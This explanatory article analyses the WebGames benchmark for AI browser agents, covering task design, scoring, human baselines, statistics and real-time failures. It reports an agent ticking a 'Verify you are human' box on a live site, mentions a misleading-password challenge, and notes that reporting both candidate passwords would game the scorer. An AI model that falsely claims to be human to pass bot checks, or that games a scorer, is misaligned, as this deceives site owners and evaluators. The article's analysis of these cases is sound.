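# WebGames: a test of AI browser agents on tasks that people find easy

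## What is WebGames, and how does it test a browser agent?

WebGames is a collection of small web-page challenges for testing AI systems that operate a web browser. Convergence AI, a London start-up, released it in February 2025 with a paper, *WebGames* (2025). Most of the challenges consist of one small task on one page, such as lining up some sliders or holding a button down for three seconds. People find nearly all of them easy. The people Convergence paid to try them solved 95.7% of the tasks, while the best AI system at release solved 43.1%.

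WebGames tests browser agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser by themselves to carry out a task given in words, such as finding the lowest price for a product or booking a table. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes one that looks at a page in its own browser and then types, clicks and scrolls.

Such an agent is usually built around a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and produces text. The model cannot click on anything itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, shows it the page, offers it a set of actions and carries them out. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this type. Its scaffold takes a screenshot and draws a numbered box round each clickable element, a technique called Set-of-Marks. The model writes down some reasoning and then gives a command, such as to click on element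 12. Asking for reasoning before each action is called ReAct prompting. The scaffold carries out the command and takes a new screenshot, and the process repeats until the model gives an answer or uses up its 15 steps. Other scaffolds give the model the accessibility tree instead of images. This is the structured text description of a page that browsers make for screen readers. The agents in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) were given this tree, which keeps most of a page's structure and is more compact than the page's full code.

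Convergence, which wrote the WebGames tasks, had a stake in the scores because it also sold Proxy, one of the browser agents it tested. Marvin Purtorab and Andy Toulis, machine-learning engineers who had worked at Shopify and then at the AI company Cohere, founded Convergence in April 2024, according to *Convergence raises $12M to build personal AI agents with long-term memory* by Balderton, the venture capital firm that led that funding round. By the time WebGames appeared, Convergence was selling unlimited use of Proxy for $20 a month and giving away five sessions a day, as VentureBeat's *The rise of browser-use agents* reported, while OpenAI offered Operator only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Even honest engineers will tend to invent tasks based on problems they have already been working on. The best safeguard is that Convergence published the code and the tasks, so anyone can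 run the test on any agent. Salesforce completed its purchase of Convergence on June 11, 2025.

### The challenges

In the project's README, Convergence says the tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI agents. They should also be fast and simple to run, so WebGames is a single-page JavaScript app that keeps all its state in the user's browser. To make evaluation easy, each task reveals a unique password when somebody solves it.

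Convergence looked for tasks that people can do and agents can't, rather than sampling at random from what people do online. Agents' low scores are partly a result of that selection, so a score of 43% does not mean that an agent would fail at more than half of ordinary web tasks.

The paper sorts the challenges into five categories: fundamental browser interactions, advanced input processing, cognitive tasks, workflow automation and interactive entertainment. The dataset on Hugging Face lists 51 tasks and labels them more loosely, with one to four tags each, such as "scroll", "memory" or "deception". (Later versions have 53 and then 150 tasks.) A dozen of the 51 show the range.

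| Challenge | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Scroll vertical | Scroll down until the password appears |
| Slider Symphony | Align a set of boxes by moving vertical sliders |
| Button Hold | Hold a button down for exactly three seconds |
| Sheep Herding | Steer wandering sheep into a pen by hovering near them with the cursor |
| Frog Crossing | Get a frog across a busy road with the keyboard |
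| River Crossing | Ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage over a river safely |
| Tab Sync | Match colours between browser tabs |
| File Credentials | Download a file and log in with the details in it |
| Shop Admin | Change product prices in a shop's admin panel |
| Chart Transcribe | Copy the data of a bar chart into a table in text form |
| Print to Reveal | Print the page to a PDF to uncover the password |
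| Prompt Defender | Find the real password on a page that tries to mislead the agent |

The tasks vary in what they test. Shop Admin and Chart Transcribe resemble work that an office might pay an agent to do. Herding sheep is not a practical task for an agent, but the game tests whether it can react to something that moves while it is deciding what to do. River Crossing is an old logic puzzle that is very likely in a language model's training data, so the difficulty may lie less in finding the solution than in carrying it out on the page. A few tasks test an agent's caution more than its skill. For example, Restricted Content opens with a warning that access is at the visitor's own risk and that the visit is being monitored.

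### One challenge from prompt to score

The dataset entry for Button Hold, for example, contains an identifier, a title, a one-line description, the page's path, the password and two tags, "button" and "timed". The tester withholds the password and gives the agent the page's address, an instruction to hold the button for exactly three seconds, and a request to report the password it finds.

The agent opens the page and sees a button. It has to hold the mouse button down on it for three seconds and then let go. An ordinary click doesn't work because it releases the button immediately. If the timing is right, the page displays the text HOLD_STEADY_2024, which the agent has to read and repeat in its closing message.

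The scorer checks whether the password occurs anywhere in the agent's last message. The README gives it as a single Python expression, `solution in messages[-1]`. The success rate is the share of challenges for which the agent reported the correct password. Convergence also supplies a set-up for Inspect AI, an open-source framework for testing models.

A strength of this check is that an agent cannot pass by announcing that it has finished. *WebPageBench* (2026), a later test that logs events inside the page as they happen, found that agents declare success far more often than the logged events show.

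The check can still go wrong in both directions. An agent that holds the button perfectly fails the task if it gets a character of the password wrong or forgets to report it at the end. But any message that contains the password passes, however the agent got it, and the passwords are public. In Prompt Defender, for example, an agent that could not tell the real password from a false one could report both and be marked correct.

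### Why everything runs inside the browser

Convergence designed WebGames to run entirely in the browser so that it wouldn't depend on anything outside it. It uses no server to store accounts or orders, and no real company's website, which could change at any time. Once a tester has the code, one command installs it and another starts it. The two best-known tests when WebGames appeared each took a different approach, and comparing them with WebGames helps explain Convergence's choice.

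WebVoyager tests agents on the live web, with 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. He and colleagues wanted the floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates because they thought a good agent has to cope with them. Using live sites makes the test realistic, but it also means nobody can say for certain whether an agent has succeeded. Flight prices change and summaries can take many forms, so only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer that the team considered stable even in the short term. For the rest, somebody has to judge the result from the record of the run.

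He and colleagues used human judges and also tried AI models in that role. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, agreed with the human verdict in 85.3% of cases, but scores varied with the choice of AI judge. The same runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, scored 55.5% with GPT-4V as the judge and 64.1% with GPT-4o itself as the judge.

Tasks on live websites can also expire. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, another test based on real websites, had expired within a year. Websites also have defences against bots, which *TimeWarp* (2026) expects to become more restrictive. By early 2025, the leading products' WebVoyager scores were also too close to distinguish them. VentureBeat reported 88% for Proxy, 87% for Operator and 89% for Browser Use, an open-source rival whose makers had altered the test's code somewhat to suit their needs.

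Zhou and colleagues instead built their own websites. WebArena consists of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store's content, all running on open-source software and filled with data from real counterparts. The tester runs these sites from Docker containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs, and scripts reset them to the same starting state. For many of the 812 tasks, a program then checks on the site whether, for example, the agent has put the right post in the right forum. This check is much firmer evidence than a judge's opinion, and the tasks still resemble real work.

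The drawbacks are different. Somebody has to write all those checking programs and host several full web applications. *WebForge* adds that such sites lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, and so make agents look more robust than they are. Realistic requests can also be vague. The five computer science students who tried a sample of WebArena's tasks completed only 78.24% of them, and half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or the job incomplete. When people fail that often, an agent's failure is harder to interpret. Most WebGames instructions are short and plain, which leaves little to misread.

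WebGames gives up much of the realism of live websites for a test that is cheap to run, the same every time and needs no judges. But artificial pages can also cover some tasks that are hard to test on the live web. He et al. left out every site that requires a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), partly to respect the sites' terms, and their agent could not drag anything. WebGames includes tasks with logins, CAPTCHAs, dragging and pop-ups, because an agent can attempt them on a purpose-built page without disturbing anyone.

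WebGames cannot reproduce the size and mess of a real site, where an agent must find the right page among thousands and then keep track of a long task. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats controlled and live tests as complementary evidence, neither of which can replace the other. That seems right here, since an agent that cannot move a slider will get stuck on any site that has one, but being able to move it doesn't mean the agent can book a holiday.

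### Tasks as unit tests

The *WebGames* paper compares its challenges to unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one part of a program does what it should. When a unit test fails, the programmer knows roughly where to look. An agent that fails to book a flight might have misread the calendar, clicked on the wrong date, forgotten the budget or run out of steps, and the result alone doesn't show which. A failure on the Scroll vertical challenge has far fewer possible causes.

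WebGames tasks resemble unit tests only up to a point. Even the smallest challenge requires the agent to read an instruction, perceive the page, act on it and report a string of text exactly. Some tasks are tagged with several demands. Color Harmony, in which the agent mixes a colour with three sliders, has the tags "color", "slider", "dexterity" and "perception". Programmers also normally write several unit tests for an important function, whereas WebGames tests many abilities with only one or two pages. Each of the 51 tasks counts for just under two percentage points of the overall score, whether it involves scrolling down or solving the Towers of Hanoi.

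A pass-or-fail score also leaves out most of what happened during the run. An agent that clears all but one of the bricks in Brick Buster scores the same as one that never finds the paddle, and an agent that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. According to VentureBeat, Operator and Proxy both handed CAPTCHAs over to the user. An agent that followed this sensible policy in the Human Verification challenge would lose the point.

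The score also leaves out time and the number of actions, which the paper leaves to future work. Speed affects the result in a handful of challenges, such as Bullseye, where the target gets faster as the agent hits it. Elsewhere, an agent that needs forty actions and ten minutes to enter today's date scores the same as one that does it in three seconds. The difference is large for anyone who pays for an agent. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), a vendor's comparison of ways for agents to operate websites, agents that used tools supplied by the site itself succeeded in 97% of attempts, against 84% to 94% for agents that worked from screenshots or the page's structure. Costs differed far more, with the site's own tools making a task three to eleven times cheaper.

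## How did people and agents score at release?

### The human baseline

Convergence recruited 20 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. All of them were workers in the United Kingdom who rated their own web literacy as good, and Convergence paid them £18 each. According to *WebGames*, they took about 80 minutes on average to complete the full set, or roughly a minute and a half per challenge.

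The 20 people solved 95.7% of the challenges. If each attempted all 51, they succeeded in 976 of 1,020 attempts and missed about two challenges each on average. Several people solved every challenge, so agents can't have lost points on challenges that nobody could solve.

The sample represents people who are comfortable online, a narrower group than the British public. DSIT (2026), the UK government's technology department, surveyed about 30,000 adults and found that 76% felt able to complete most digital tasks without difficulty. The share was 88% to 94% in the age groups up to 44, 59% among adults with a disability, and 13% among people aged 85 or over. A cross-section of the population would probably have scored below 95.7%, especially on the games that need quick, steady hand movements. Web-literate people still seem a sensible comparison for a browser agent, since they would otherwise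 do its work.

Many tests of AI models have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of vision-language models and found that 52 lacked one. Of the other 49, only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Convergence gives all three, although the qualifications are only self-reported. The standard also calls for the test conditions and any differences between the human test and the AI test. In its account of the human study, Convergence doesn't mention whether people could look things up or how long they could keep retrying a game such as Frog Crossing.

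### How the agents worked

The people used a computer in the ordinary way, while most of the agents received screenshots and chose from a short list of actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, and a large and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL all used the same scaffold. Convergence built it around the Chromium browser and Playwright, which lets programs control a browser. The company used Set-of-Marks because it judged that most of these models could not work out exact positions on a screen.

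Each run repeated much the same cycle as in WebVoyager. The model received a screenshot with numbered elements and a text list of those elements, and it could see only the two most recent screenshots and lists. In a reasoning step, it summarised what had changed, decided whether the task was complete and considered what to do next. It then made one tool call. The run ended when the model declared the task complete or exceeded the tester's preset step limit.

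Convergence kept only two observations to save space, so an agent on its tenth step can no longer see what the page looked like on its fifth. A single image can take up thousands of tokens, the units in which a model processes its input, and some tasks take more than 50 steps.

The paper describes this arrangement as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose full state it cannot see. In WebGames, the world is the web page, the observations are the screenshots and lists, and the actions are the tool calls. A page's full state can include things that no screenshot shows, such as how long the browser has registered a button as held down.

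The tools that the paper's appendix defines for this scaffold include:

- going to a web address;
- searching Google, for which the model first writes a plan for its query;
- clicking on an element, which the model identifies by its number;
- typing text into one or more numbered elements, with the option of submitting it.

These tools suit ordinary browsing. A Google search doesn't help with aligning a slider, and the click tool accepts only an element's number, so a model can't use it to click an arbitrary point on the page.

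Convergence gave Claude Computer-Use, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Linux machine instead of only a browser. The agent had no numbered marks and controlled the mouse by giving screen coordinates, so it could point at anything, including places that a marking script would have missed. Like the models in the shared scaffold, it wrote a reasoning step before each action.

Proxy worked in a web browser, but Convergence left its scaffolding entry blank. The scores of the four models in the shared scaffold are comparable with one another because only the model changes. Claude and Proxy used tools different from that scaffold, so their scores reflect both the model and the tools.

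### The scores

The table gives the results from February 2025, all for models that their makers have long since replaced. The numbers of tasks solved were calculated from the published percentages.

| Who took the test | Set-up | Tasks solved | Success rate | Printed ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | Computer | 976 of 1,020 attempts | 95.7% | 0.6 |
| Proxy | Web browser, scaffold not described | 22 of 51 | 43.1% | 7.0 |
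| GPT-4o | Web browser, Set-of-Marks, ReAct | 21 of 51 | 41.2% | 7.0 |
| Claude Computer-Use | Linux machine, coordinates, ReAct | 18 of 51 | 35.3% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72b | Web browser, Set-of-Marks, ReAct | 15 of 51 | 29.4% | 6.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Web browser, Set-of-Marks, ReAct | 14 of 51 | 27.5% | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7b | Web browser, Set-of-Marks, ReAct | 7 of 51 | 13.7% | 4.9 |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists late October 2025 as the planned retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By February 2026, Anthropic had also retired the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month, though developers could still use it. A later version of *WebGames* tests Gemini-2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL in place of the older models.

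The abstract in the PDF of *WebGames* gives the best score at release as 41.2%. The abstract on arXiv, the online archive that hosts the paper, gives 43.1%, as does Hugging Face's page for *WebGames*. Both figures come from the same results table, in which GPT-4o scored 41.2% and Proxy scored 43.1%.

The PDF's conclusion calls GPT-4o the "best-performing model", which is fair if Proxy counts as a finished product and only general-purpose models are compared. But the abstract refers to the best "AI system", which includes Proxy, so Proxy's 43.1% is the figure that fits. Convergence presumably corrected the online abstract but not the PDF. The two figures differ by one task.

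### How much of this could be chance?

Every agent's score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 51, which suggests that each agent attempted each task once. With so few tasks, luck can move a score by several points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error then estimates how far the score would typically shift if the tester drew a different sample. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with p as the share it passes and n as the number of tasks, his formula comes to:

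standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / (n − 1) )

GPT-4o solved 21 of 51 tasks, a success rate (p) of 0.412. Its error is therefore √(0.412 × 0.588 / 50) = 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points. The same calculation gives 6.8 points for Claude, which solved 18 tasks. Both results match the printed ± figures, as do those for the other four agents. Dividing by 51 instead of 50 would give 6.9 for GPT-4o. Inspect AI, the testing framework that WebGames supports, uses the same formula as Miller, so Convergence probably took its error figures from Inspect AI.

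The printed ± is therefore a single standard error. Roughly doubling it gives a 95% confidence interval, which for GPT-4o runs from 27.5% to 54.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals tend to be too narrow when a test is small. In their simulations with 100 questions per test, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

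They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, in the Inspect AI manual, now also recommends it for pass-or-fail scores. GPT-4o's Wilson interval runs from 28.8% to 54.8%, so the choice of method makes little difference here, though it matters more for scores close to 0% or 100%.

The larger pool in Miller's reasoning would have to consist of tasks like those in WebGames, so none of these ranges covers ordinary websites.

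**The gap between people and agents.** Proxy scored 52.6 points below the human baseline. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here it is about 7.0 points, so the gap is about 7.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least two standard errors only about one time in twenty, and a gap this large almost never.

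The human baseline's ± of 0.6 is too small, however. The formula gives that figure if the 1,020 attempts are treated as independent, since √(0.957 × 0.043 / 1,019) is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. But the attempts came from 20 people doing the same 51 tasks, and people tend to fail the same tasks. Miller points out that pooling repeated answers to the same question breaks the formula's assumption of independence. Convergence may instead have calculated the error from the spread of the 20 people's total scores, which could also give about 0.6, but that would still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

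A rough upper limit on the standard error is 2.9 points. The error would be that large if all 20 people had passed and failed exactly the same tasks, because the study would then contain no more information about the tasks than one person's attempt. That cannot have happened, since some people passed everything and others did not. Even with an error of 2.9 points, the gap between people and Proxy would be almost seven standard errors wide.

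Proxy solved one task more than GPT-4o and four more than Claude. Its lead over Claude is 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper cites Proxy's score to suggest that designs specialised for web interaction may have an advantage over general-purpose models. That may be true, but a lead of one task over GPT-4o is very weak evidence for it.

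When two systems take the same test, Miller recommends comparing them task by task instead of by their totals, because the same tasks tend to be easy for different agents. This requires knowing which tasks each agent solved, but the totals are enough to work out the best case for Proxy, in which it solved all 18 of the tasks Claude solved and four others. Only those four tasks would then separate the two agents. If each were equally likely to go either way, one of the two agents would win all four one time in eight. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so Proxy's lead over Claude falls short even in this case, and GPT-4o's lead of three tasks is weaker still.

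The small Qwen model solved 15 fewer tasks than Proxy, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors that is hard to explain by chance. The larger Qwen model solved eight more tasks than the small one in the same scaffold, a borderline difference at 1.9 standard errors. The larger Qwen model and Gemini differed by only one task.

Running each agent several times would have made the scores more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error). More attempts can remove at most two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If WebGames behaved like that example, four attempts per task would have cut GPT-4o's standard error from 7.0 points to about 5. Separating the top three agents would have taken many more tasks.

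## Why did agents fail tasks that people found easy?

Convergence attributes the failures to "fundamental limitations" in current AI systems, a phrase repeated in the later version of *WebGames*, which has 150 challenges. *WebGames* names timing, spatial reasoning and adapting to change as weak points. But some failures had simpler causes. Most of the agents had no way to drag anything, and Claude refused a task that it could probably have done.

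Convergence compares the gap between people and agents to the one on the ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People do well at these puzzles and AI models did badly for years, but that gap has since closed. The Decoder describes the first two sets of ARC puzzles as effectively saturated, largely because of better scaffolds, though it says the models also had to improve a great deal.

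The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the best entry in a contest on preview games scored 12.58%. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an off-the-shelf model has since achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using VISTA, a scaffold that lets a model look back at earlier screens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If the WebGames gap resembles the ARC gap, it probably reflects the limits of one generation of models and scaffolds more than a fundamental limit.

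### What does a low score prove?

Convergence also argues that an agent with a low score will certainly be unable to use some parts of modern websites, however intelligent it is.

Some individual failures happen because the agent cannot perform a required action. If a control responds only to dragging and the agent cannot drag, better reasoning will not help. But this doesn't fully explain the total score, because an agent can also lose points in ways that have little to do with websites. It might solve River Crossing incorrectly, lose its sheep, or copy one character of a password wrongly. And with only one attempt per task, a single failure doesn't show that the agent would always fail.

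Real websites often offer more than one way to do the same task. A shop with a price slider may also have a box for typing the maximum price, but a WebGames challenge usually removes such alternatives on purpose. We would need to know which tasks an agent failed and why before concluding that part of the web is inaccessible to it.

### Which tasks did the tools rule out?

Besides opening pages, searching, clicking and typing, the four models in Convergence's shared scaffold could scroll, go back, wait and reload. They could not drag, hover, hold a click, right-click, press a key combination or upload a file. At least seven of the 51 challenges appear to need an action that these models did not have:

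| Missing action | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Dragging a slider | Slider Symphony, Color Harmony |
| Holding the mouse button down | Button Hold |
| Steering with the cursor or the keyboard | Sheep Herding, Frog Crossing, Brick Buster |
| Printing the page | Print to Reveal |

The count is inferred from the tool list in the paper's appendix and the short task descriptions, and Convergence doesn't report it. It could be slightly too high, because a slider built as a standard form element might accept a typed value, and a game might respond to ordinary letters. It could also be slightly too low, because the models had no tool for switching tabs or opening a downloaded file, so Tab Sync and File Credentials may belong on the list too.

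Button Hold mostly tests whether an agent has a tool for holding down a button, rather than whether it can time the hold. GPT-4o had only an ordinary click, so it would have failed even if it had understood the instruction and found the button. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a later agent, made by Vardanyan's company, FillApp, whose click tool has an optional setting for how long to hold the button. The model only has to set this to 3,000 milliseconds, and the software does the timing.

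The scaffold therefore accounts for part of the gap between people and these four agents. Seven impossible tasks would have limited even a perfect model to 44 of 51, or 86.3%. But GPT-4o missed 30 tasks, so those seven would explain less than a quarter of its failures.

The scores are also direct evidence that the models mattered. GPT-4o solved 21 tasks with the shared tools, so those 21 were possible. The small Qwen model solved seven with the same tools, so it failed at least 14 tasks that were possible with them. By the same reasoning, Gemini failed at least seven possible tasks. More freedom with the mouse did not guarantee a better result either, because Claude could point anywhere on the screen and solved fewer tasks than GPT-4o.

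Having the right tool isn't always enough either. FillApp's agent could drag but still failed Slider Symphony and Color Harmony. Vardanyan attributes these failures to the model's vision, but his drag tool moves from one listed element to another, so it may have been unable to drop a slider's handle at an arbitrary point.

Convergence could reasonably defend testing finished products such as Proxy on the grounds that users care about the whole system. Somebody who wants a holiday booked doesn't care whether the agent failed because of its model or because its scaffold lacked a drag tool. This defence is weaker for the other comparisons, because Convergence built the shared scaffold itself and OpenAI's Operator isn't in the results. The cause of a failure also determines the remedy. A programmer can quickly add support for holding down a click, while poor spatial reasoning may require a better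 model.

### Why are moving targets so hard?

A web page can keep changing while a browser agent processes a screenshot of it. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the usual interval between screenshots as three to five seconds. At that pace, an agent playing Frog Crossing picks a gap in the traffic that has closed by the time it moves the frog.

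Zhao and colleagues explain that the delay makes every action out of date by the full length of the model's thinking time and limits the agent to one action per call to the model. GPT-6.1 Sol, the OpenAI model in most of their experiments, took a median of 6.1 seconds per call even at low reasoning effort. A person can look at the road and tap a key several times in six seconds.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated the first problem with a task where the agent must click a drifting balloon. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks aimed at the balloon's original position always missed. When the scaffold updated the position from the latest screenshot just before clicking, every click hit, even though the model took exactly as long to think.

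Calling the model a second time was worse than keeping its original decision. When the target moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click always hit, but the second call took so long that the new click always missed. Updating the click's position doesn't help in a task where a trading signal reverses, because the agent has to change its decision.

Delay is easy to confuse with lack of skill. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, separated the two by running the same 100 small games at different speeds. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had these pass rates:

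| Speed of the game | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| Slowed 4 times | 17% |
| Slowed 16 times | 48% |
| Slowed 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Most of Astra's failures at normal speed therefore came from the delay, since the games were otherwise the same. More reasoning helped only when there was time for it. Raising the effort from low to very high increased Astra's score from 58% to 75% with the game paused, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed. These games are also much harder for people than WebGames. One author, seeing them for the first time, solved nine of a sample of 20.

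Agents do better on some changing pages when they can observe more, but not in fast games. Li and Shi gave agents extra images taken between the usual screenshots, transcripts of any speech, and written notes on what had changed. With these additions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82 of 100 tasks with moving or spoken content, up from 38. But agents generally did worse in the games category because the extra processing slowed them down.

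Letting the model write code for the fast part of a task works better. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed this, Astra's pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. In a game with a moving keyboard, for example, Astra wrote a script that found each key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The gain depends on the model's programming ability, and the pass rate of a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, rose only from 1% to 5%.

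Zhao and colleagues built this approach into a scaffold called AutoPILOT. The model can write a short program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds, then returns control to the model when it finishes or something unexpected happens. They tested it on 120 real-time browser games, where the model could start again after losing, within a fixed budget. GPT-6.1 Sol eventually won in 68.6% of its sessions with AutoPILOT and 38.3% with VISTA. In games where standing still is dangerous, as it is for the frog on the road, it won in 62.5% with AutoPILOT and 16.7% with VISTA.

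The same model did far better with another scaffold, which is strong evidence that failure in a fast game doesn't reflect a fixed limit of the model. GPT-4o still might not have done well with the same help in February 2025, because it would have had to write a working program for an unfamiliar game, and none of these experiments tested whether it could.

### ChatGPT Atlas and web games

In *Can Agent Conquer Web?* (October 2025), Zhang, Li and Cui tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, on popular web games outside the WebGames collection. They told the agent to try its best until it got stuck, gave it no further help, and ran ten trials of each of four games.

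| Game | Measure | Atlas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex Runner | Average score | 45.5 | 388.9 |
| Flappy Bird | Average number of pipes passed | 0 | 2.9 |
| 2048 | Average score | 2,242 | 3,463 |
| Sudoku, medium | Average time | 2 min 28 s | 10–12 min |

In T-Rex Runner, the player has to jump over obstacles, and Atlas failed at the first one in nine of ten trials because it jumped too late. In Flappy Bird, where the player taps to keep a bird in the air, it passed no pipes. It clicked more often from trial to trial, but its timing did not improve. Atlas solved every puzzle correctly in Sudoku, which doesn't require timed moves, as we would expect if delay caused its failures in the other two games.

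Delay doesn't explain why Atlas had a lower average than people in 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together with no time limit. Atlas repeated a fixed cycle of up, right, down and left without any apparent plan. However, its lower average is weak evidence that it plays worse than people. If the human average also comes from ten games, as Atlas's does, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

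Atlas also struggled to learn unfamiliar controls. In Stein.world, an online role-playing game that the team examined separately, it spent more than 20 minutes failing to leave the first room. After the team told it which keys to use, it got out within eight minutes, so better instructions fixed part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues call their observations preliminary. The human comparison is rough because the Sudoku times come from published averages and the other human scores come from a small set of first attempts. But the agents failed at T-Rex Runner and Flappy Bird so consistently that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse those results.

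### Did safety training hold Claude back?

Convergence suggests that safety training lowered Claude's score. It gives the example of a challenge that requires the agent to tick a box stating that it is human, which Claude refused to do.

Claude failed one task because of that refusal, which lowered its score by about two percentage points. It finished three tasks behind GPT-4o, so it would still have been two behind if it had ticked the box. Chance or its different set-up could explain that remaining gap. Claude may have refused other tasks too, and Restricted Content is an obvious candidate because it warns about monitoring. But one example isn't enough to show that safety training explains Claude's ranking.

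A refusal should count as a failure if the score measures completed work, because the user's task remains undone. But counting it is misleading if the score measures ability, since an agent that can click on buttons can presumably tick a box. The agent also has a good reason to refuse, because the statement is false and site owners use such boxes to keep automated visitors out. Ticking one on a test page harms nobody, but a test that rewards it also rewards behaviour that many site owners are trying to prevent. It would be better to report refusals separately from failed attempts.

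Later agents have been more willing to tick such boxes. In July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ticked a "Verify you are human" box on a live website, according to a Reddit user's screenshots, which Futurism described. The agent treated the click as an ordinary step in its task. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classes the event as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. FillApp's agent apparently ticked the WebGames box too, since Vardanyan attributes all its failures to vision, reaction time or fine control of the cursor.

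An agent that is willing to tick a box may still fail harder checks. *Open CaptchaWorld*, by Luo, Li and colleagues, tested agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% of the CAPTCHAs, and the best agent solved 40.0%.

An agent can also gain access by identifying itself as an agent. OpenAI signs its agent's requests so that a website or its security provider can verify where they come from and decide whether to let the agent in. If the site accepts agents, the agent does not need to claim to be human.

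## How have later agents done on WebGames?

The highest published score on WebGames is 45 of 53 challenges, or about 85%, which Vardanyan reported for FillApp's agent in November 2025. Earlier that year, other agents scored between 45% and 50%. There don't appear to be published WebGames scores for the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Scores of about 50%

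In April and May 2025, Microsoft tested its own agent system on a version of WebGames with 53 challenges. *Magentic-UI* (2025) explains that the system normally lets a person approve its plan and step in when it gets stuck, but the team ran this test without a person. The system scored 45.5%. The results table lists the model as o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but a footnote lists it as GPT-4o. According to the footnote, the team also added two tools, one for uploading files and one for right-clicking and holding a click.

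If the footnote is right, the result is close to a rerun of GPT-4o with more tools. GPT-4o scored 41.2% in Convergence's scaffold, where it could not hold a click. The new score is only about four points higher, less than half a standard error. The extra tools may have helped with a task or two, but they clearly didn't fix whatever made GPT-4o fail the others.

Magentic-UI made a new plan partway through 52.9% of the WebGames tasks, which is close to its failure rate. The team attributes this to the password appearing only on success, which lets the agent tell that it hasn't finished and keep trying. On most other tests, it has to judge for itself when to stop.

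Convergence also presented an expanded version of *WebGames*, with 150 challenges, at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It sorted the challenges into five new domains: technical fluency, real-time responsiveness, adversarial resistance, cognitive abilities and visual comprehension. The best AI system scored 48%.

The 48% score is about five points higher than Proxy's 43.1%, but the two scores come from different tests. Nearly two thirds of the challenges are new, and they could be easier or harder than the old ones. If they are harder, agents improved by more than five points. The difference could also be due to chance. A score of 48% on 150 challenges has a standard error of 4.1 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about eight points.

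The human baseline in the new version is again 95.7%. Convergence doesn't say in the abstract whether it ran another study, but it probably reused the old figure. At the pace of the first participants, 150 challenges would take each person almost four hours, and a new study on mostly new tasks would be unlikely to match the old result to a tenth of a percentage point. If so, the 95.7% is evidence that people find the original tasks easy, but not that they find the hundred or so new ones easy.

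Vardanyan also cites a result from the project's code repository. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in the open-source scaffold Browser Use, solved about 50% of the challenges, the best score among the agents Convergence tested. This may be the same result as the 48%, since the ICML version also tested Gemini-2.5. The older Gemini-1.5-Pro had scored 27.5% in Convergence's original scaffold, but the two results differ in both model and scaffold.

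### How FillApp's agent reached 85%

FillApp's agent reads a page mainly as text. After each action, the scaffold gives the model a new accessibility tree, which lets it read the whole page without scrolling. Every element in the tree has a number. Each number also has a version, and the scaffold rejects a click on an element from an outdated version of the page. If the text isn't enough, the model can request a screenshot. If something appears only as an image, the model can pass the screenshot to a separate vision model, which finds the clickable regions and returns them as another numbered list.

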